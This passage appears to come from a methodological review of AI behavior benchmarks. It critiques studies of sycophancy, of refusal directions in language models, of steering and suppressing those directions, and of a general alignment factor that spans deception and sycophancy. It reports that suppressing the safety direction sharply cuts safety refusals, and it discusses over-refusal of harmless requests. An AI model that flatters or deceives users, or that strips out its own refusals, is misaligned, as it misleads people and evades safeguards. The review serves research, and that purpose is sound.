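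The scale also defines sycophancy differently from the studies of factual answers. A chatbot scores higher on uncritical agreement if it supports the user's viewpoint, whether or not the user is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues would count agreement with a correct claim as genuine rather than sycophantic. A low correlation between the scale and a test of false agreement could therefore come from the difference in definitions. Batzner and colleagues had already found five core ways of measuring sycophancy, so researchers should expect this problem whenever they combine benchmarks.

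### Three benchmarks during training

The three benchmarks that Yang and colleagues ran on checkpoints of three open models differ in almost everything:

- SycEval gives a model mathematical and medical questions, then objects to its answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is how often the model gives up a correct answer.
- The opinion benchmark describes a user's background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is how often it chooses the user's.
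- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and scores whether the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

A weak correlation among these scores could come from differences in the behavior, the response format or the topic. Each benchmark also used a different language model as its judge.

The changes in the scores are still informative. SycEval was the score that fell between the first two checkpoints while the other two rose. The table shows the later changes, from the end of supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) to the final model, in percentage points:

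| Language model | Gives up correct answers | Echoes the user's opinion | Validates the user in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −10.8 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +7.4 | +13.9 | +2.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.2 | +8.7 | −0.5 |

All three scores rose in OLMo and fell or stayed level in SmolLM3, as they might under a common influence, but in Tülu the opinion score rose while the other two fell. Across the three models, changes in the first two scores correlate at .93. With only three cases, two unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work here because it divides by √(3 − 3), which is zero.

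The final opinion scores were also nearly identical, from 91.7% to 93.5%. Scores this close together would be a poor basis for a correlation even with many more models.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. They mainly studied harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are incomplete, unanswerable, or beyond their abilities.

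Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Seven concern safety or policy, including hate speech, crime and professional advice. One of these seven comes from a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four categories concern unclear or impossible requests, such as transcribing a recording the model can't hear.

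In Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, the researchers describe typical cosines between categories as .4 to .6. The individual values vary more than this suggests. Of the 55 pairs, 18 fall in that range, 26 are higher and 11 are lower. Averaging them by group gives a clearer picture:

| Pairs of categories | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both about safety or policy | 21 | .71 |
| Both about unclear or impossible requests | 6 | .65 |
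| One from each group | 28 | .42 |

Noise lowers cosines between estimated directions, as it lowers correlations between test scores. Joad and colleagues checked for this by repeatedly drawing 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones, then comparing directions from different draws within the same category. The average cosines ranged from .975 to .990, so correcting for noise would raise a cosine of .42 only to about .43.

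This stability is slightly overstated for small categories. There were only 50 hate-speech prompts, for example, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14. The check also used prompts from the same source each time. General safety prompts came from two datasets, and the cosine between the directions computed from each was only .66. One of these directions had a higher cosine, .72, with the direction for unanswerable questions from its own dataset. That comparison fails Campbell and Fiske's requirement that two measures of one trait agree more than measures of different traits that share a method. Overall, content still mattered more than the dataset.

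The comparison group can also raise the cosines. For ten of the 11 categories, the researchers subtracted the average activations of prompts drawn from the same harmless pool. If the averages for two categories and for the harmless prompts are unrelated and equally far from a common center, subtracting the harmless average from both category averages produces two directions with a cosine of .50. A shared baseline makes two difference scores correlate in the same way.

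The safety category with its own harmless prompts had an average cosine of .12 with the four unclear or impossible categories, compared with .47 for the other six safety categories. That fits the explanation, although one of those six averaged only .24 despite using the shared pool. Separate harmless prompts for each category would give a fairer estimate of what the refusals have in common.

### Steering refusal

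Although the directions differ, steering along them had similar effects. Joad and colleagues tested each direction in Gemma, Llama and Qwen on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that each model refused half of each kind before steering. With strong steering, most directions made the models refuse more than 90% of both. The researchers describe this as a single control knob that moves a model toward refusing everything.

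Part of the similarity is a ceiling effect, because any two directions look alike once the model refuses nearly every request. At a weaker setting, Gemma refused 91–99% of harmful requests with all 11 directions, but it refused anywhere from 38% to 82% of harmless ones, depending on the direction. One exception at the strong setting was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates near 50%, so it seems to have had little effect on refusal in that model.

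The directions differed more clearly in how the models refused. Asked how to steal from an old woman, a model replied that it didn't understand when it was steered along the direction for incomplete requests. Other directions led it to explain that it had no body or that stealing is wrong. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person always produced refusals about what the model is or can do. This result didn't fully generalize to Llama and Qwen, where the most common explanation was safety.

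The researchers also suppressed the safety direction. Gemma still refused 34–45% of the unclear or impossible requests it had refused before, depending on the category, but no more than 15% of the previously refused requests in any safety category. This single dissociation suggests that safety refusals depend more on that direction than the other refusals do, but it doesn't show that the two groups have entirely separate mechanisms.

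### A shared core and a general factor

To find out what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as combinations of a small number of features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that best distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. A large core of features appeared on every list, while others appeared on only one or a few.

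The paper reports a core of 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, but this conflicts with its pairwise comparisons. The two least similar lists shared only 787, 767 and 731 features in the three layers, and the core can't be larger than that overlap. Lists this long may also include many features that hardly distinguish refusal. The shared core is probably real, because directions built from only ten features per category also increased refusals, but its size is uncertain.

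This resembles a general factor with specific parts. If we treat cosines like correlations, the core accounts for about 42% of each direction and the safety group adds another 29%, which would explain the average of .71 within that group. But the analogy fails in an important way, because a general factor describes differences between models and these features come from within one model. If every model had the core at the same strength, it wouldn't make refusal tests correlate, so Desai and colleagues' near-zero correlations are compatible with such a core.

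A general factor also needs scores that can vary. The core seems to affect whether a model refuses, while the specific features affect what it says when it refuses. A benchmark that counts only refusals would therefore miss most of the specific features' effects.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones mixes two differences, whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses. Joad and colleagues also made comparisons that hold harmfulness constant:

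| Comparison | Does harmfulness differ? | Does refusal differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful and answered harmless requests | Yes | Yes |
| Refused and answered harmful requests | No | Yes |
| Refused and answered harmless requests | No | Yes |

The directions from the last two comparisons had a cosine of only .28, though they should be nearly the same if refusal had one direction whatever the request. The cosine between the first and third was .10. Noise explains little of this. Repeated estimates of those two directions had average cosines of .92 and .77, and correcting for this noise raises the .10 only to about .12. The usual "refusal direction" may therefore reflect the harmfulness of a request as much as the decision to refuse it.

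Zhao and colleagues (2025) also argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two have separate representations. Joad and colleagues suggest that models may already encode harmfulness in earlier layers and at the end of the user's request, before the point where they measured refusal. Yeo and colleagues found separate sets of features for harm and refusal.

The difference between recognizing harm and refusing is a stronger reason for a split than the low cosines between categories of refusal, because recognition and refusal have different roles. A model can fail to recognize a harmful request, recognize it and comply anyway, or refuse a harmless one. A single refusal score combines these failures, which a developer would probably need to fix in different ways. However, this split doesn't establish whether refusal itself is several constructs.

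### A general factor in 37 behaviors

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, correlated behaviors across models. They tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios, many with several rounds of pressure. The scenarios covered 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, deception, privacy protection and producing harmful content. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, scored every reply from 1 to 5.

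The behaviors correlated at .54 on average. The first principal component, the weighted total that captures the most variance, accounted for 60.2% of it, and the second for only 7.8%. Sycophancy scores, where higher means less sycophantic, correlated at .885 with the first component. Petrova and Burden conclude that alignment behaves as a unified construct, much like general intelligence.

They support this with several indicators that agree, including the 60.2%, the mostly positive correlations and an internal consistency of .978. These are largely the same fact, and neither the 60.2% nor the .978 adds much to the average correlation. If 37 measures all correlated at .54, the first component would account for (1 + 36 × .54) / 37 = 55% of the variance, and the Spearman-Brown formula would give a reliability of .98 for their total.

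They also found that only the first component was larger than random data would produce. But with 24 models and 37 behaviors, this test can detect only very broad factors. In random data, the first component often accounts for as much variance as about five behaviors. A specific factor shared by three kinds of sycophancy could account for at most three behaviors' variance, so the test would almost certainly miss it.

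Several of the behaviors are also similar to each other. Deception and strategic deception correlated at .93, and the list also includes honesty, deception resistance and lying by omission. Counting similar behaviors separately makes the first component larger, which is a statistical consequence of the jangle fallacy.

Capability explains part of the general factor. Among the 19 models that had both scores, the factor correlated at .72 with a general index of capability, with a 95% interval from about .39 to .89. If capability is related to the behaviors only through the general factor, a typical behavior correlates with capability at about .56. Two behaviors that correlate at .54 would then have a partial correlation, controlling for capability, of (.54 − .31) / (1 − .31) = .33. Adjusting for capability may also remove real differences in alignment. Petrova and Burden suggest that developers'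 training might explain why the behaviors vary together.

The scores may also agree partly because the same judge rated every behavior. Petrova and Burden found that this judge's scores correlated at .84 with people's ratings of 50 conversations, and that judges from OpenAI and Google ranked replies similarly. They also found almost no favoritism toward Anthropic's own models. But all three judges might favor the same polished style across every behavior.

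Language models may distinguish less sharply than people between the facets of a behavior, which would inflate a general factor in their ratings. On the sycophancy scale, people rated the flattering chatbots as only about half a standard deviation more excited than the others. When three language models rated the full set of conversations, the difference was over 3.5 standard deviations, nearly as large as the differences for agreement and flattery.

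None of this conflicts with the evidence for splitting sycophancy. Petrova and Burden gave each model one sycophancy score that combined behaviors such as accepting bad financial figures from a confident founder and encouraging a depressed user's risky career plan. This lets them conclude that models with better sycophancy scores tend to behave better elsewhere, but they would have to score the behaviors separately to tell whether sycophancy is one construct.

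### The studies against the seven checks

"Partly" in this table means that a study met a check for only some behaviors, or at a different level from differences between models.

| Check | Vennemeyer and colleagues | *The Social Sycophancy Scale* | Joad and colleagues | Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare a prediction | Partly: for steering, not for correlations | Met for ratings: the third study tested the second study's structure | Unmet: no expected value | Unmet: exploratory |
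| 2. Measure reliability | Partly: for directions, not for models' scores | Met for ratings | Partly: for directions, not for models' scores | Partly: for the total, not for each behavior |
| 3. Correct the correlation | Not tested | Partly: factor correlations among ratings | Not tested | Not tested |
| 4. Use two methods | Partly: for agreement, not for praise | Partly: people and language models used the same questions | Partly: two datasets for general safety | Partly: several judges, one kind of scenario |
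| 5. Compare with a general factor | Not tested | Partly: among ratings | Not tested: shared features are not a general factor | Partly: no test on new developers' models |
| 6. Look for separate causes or consequences | Partly: good for praise, weak for the two kinds of agreement | Partly: facets relate differently to trust | Partly: similar refusal rates, different explanations | Not tested |
| 7. Replicate | Partly: steering in models from two developers | Unmet: new raters, same pool of conversations | Partly: steering in three models, cosines in one | Not tested |
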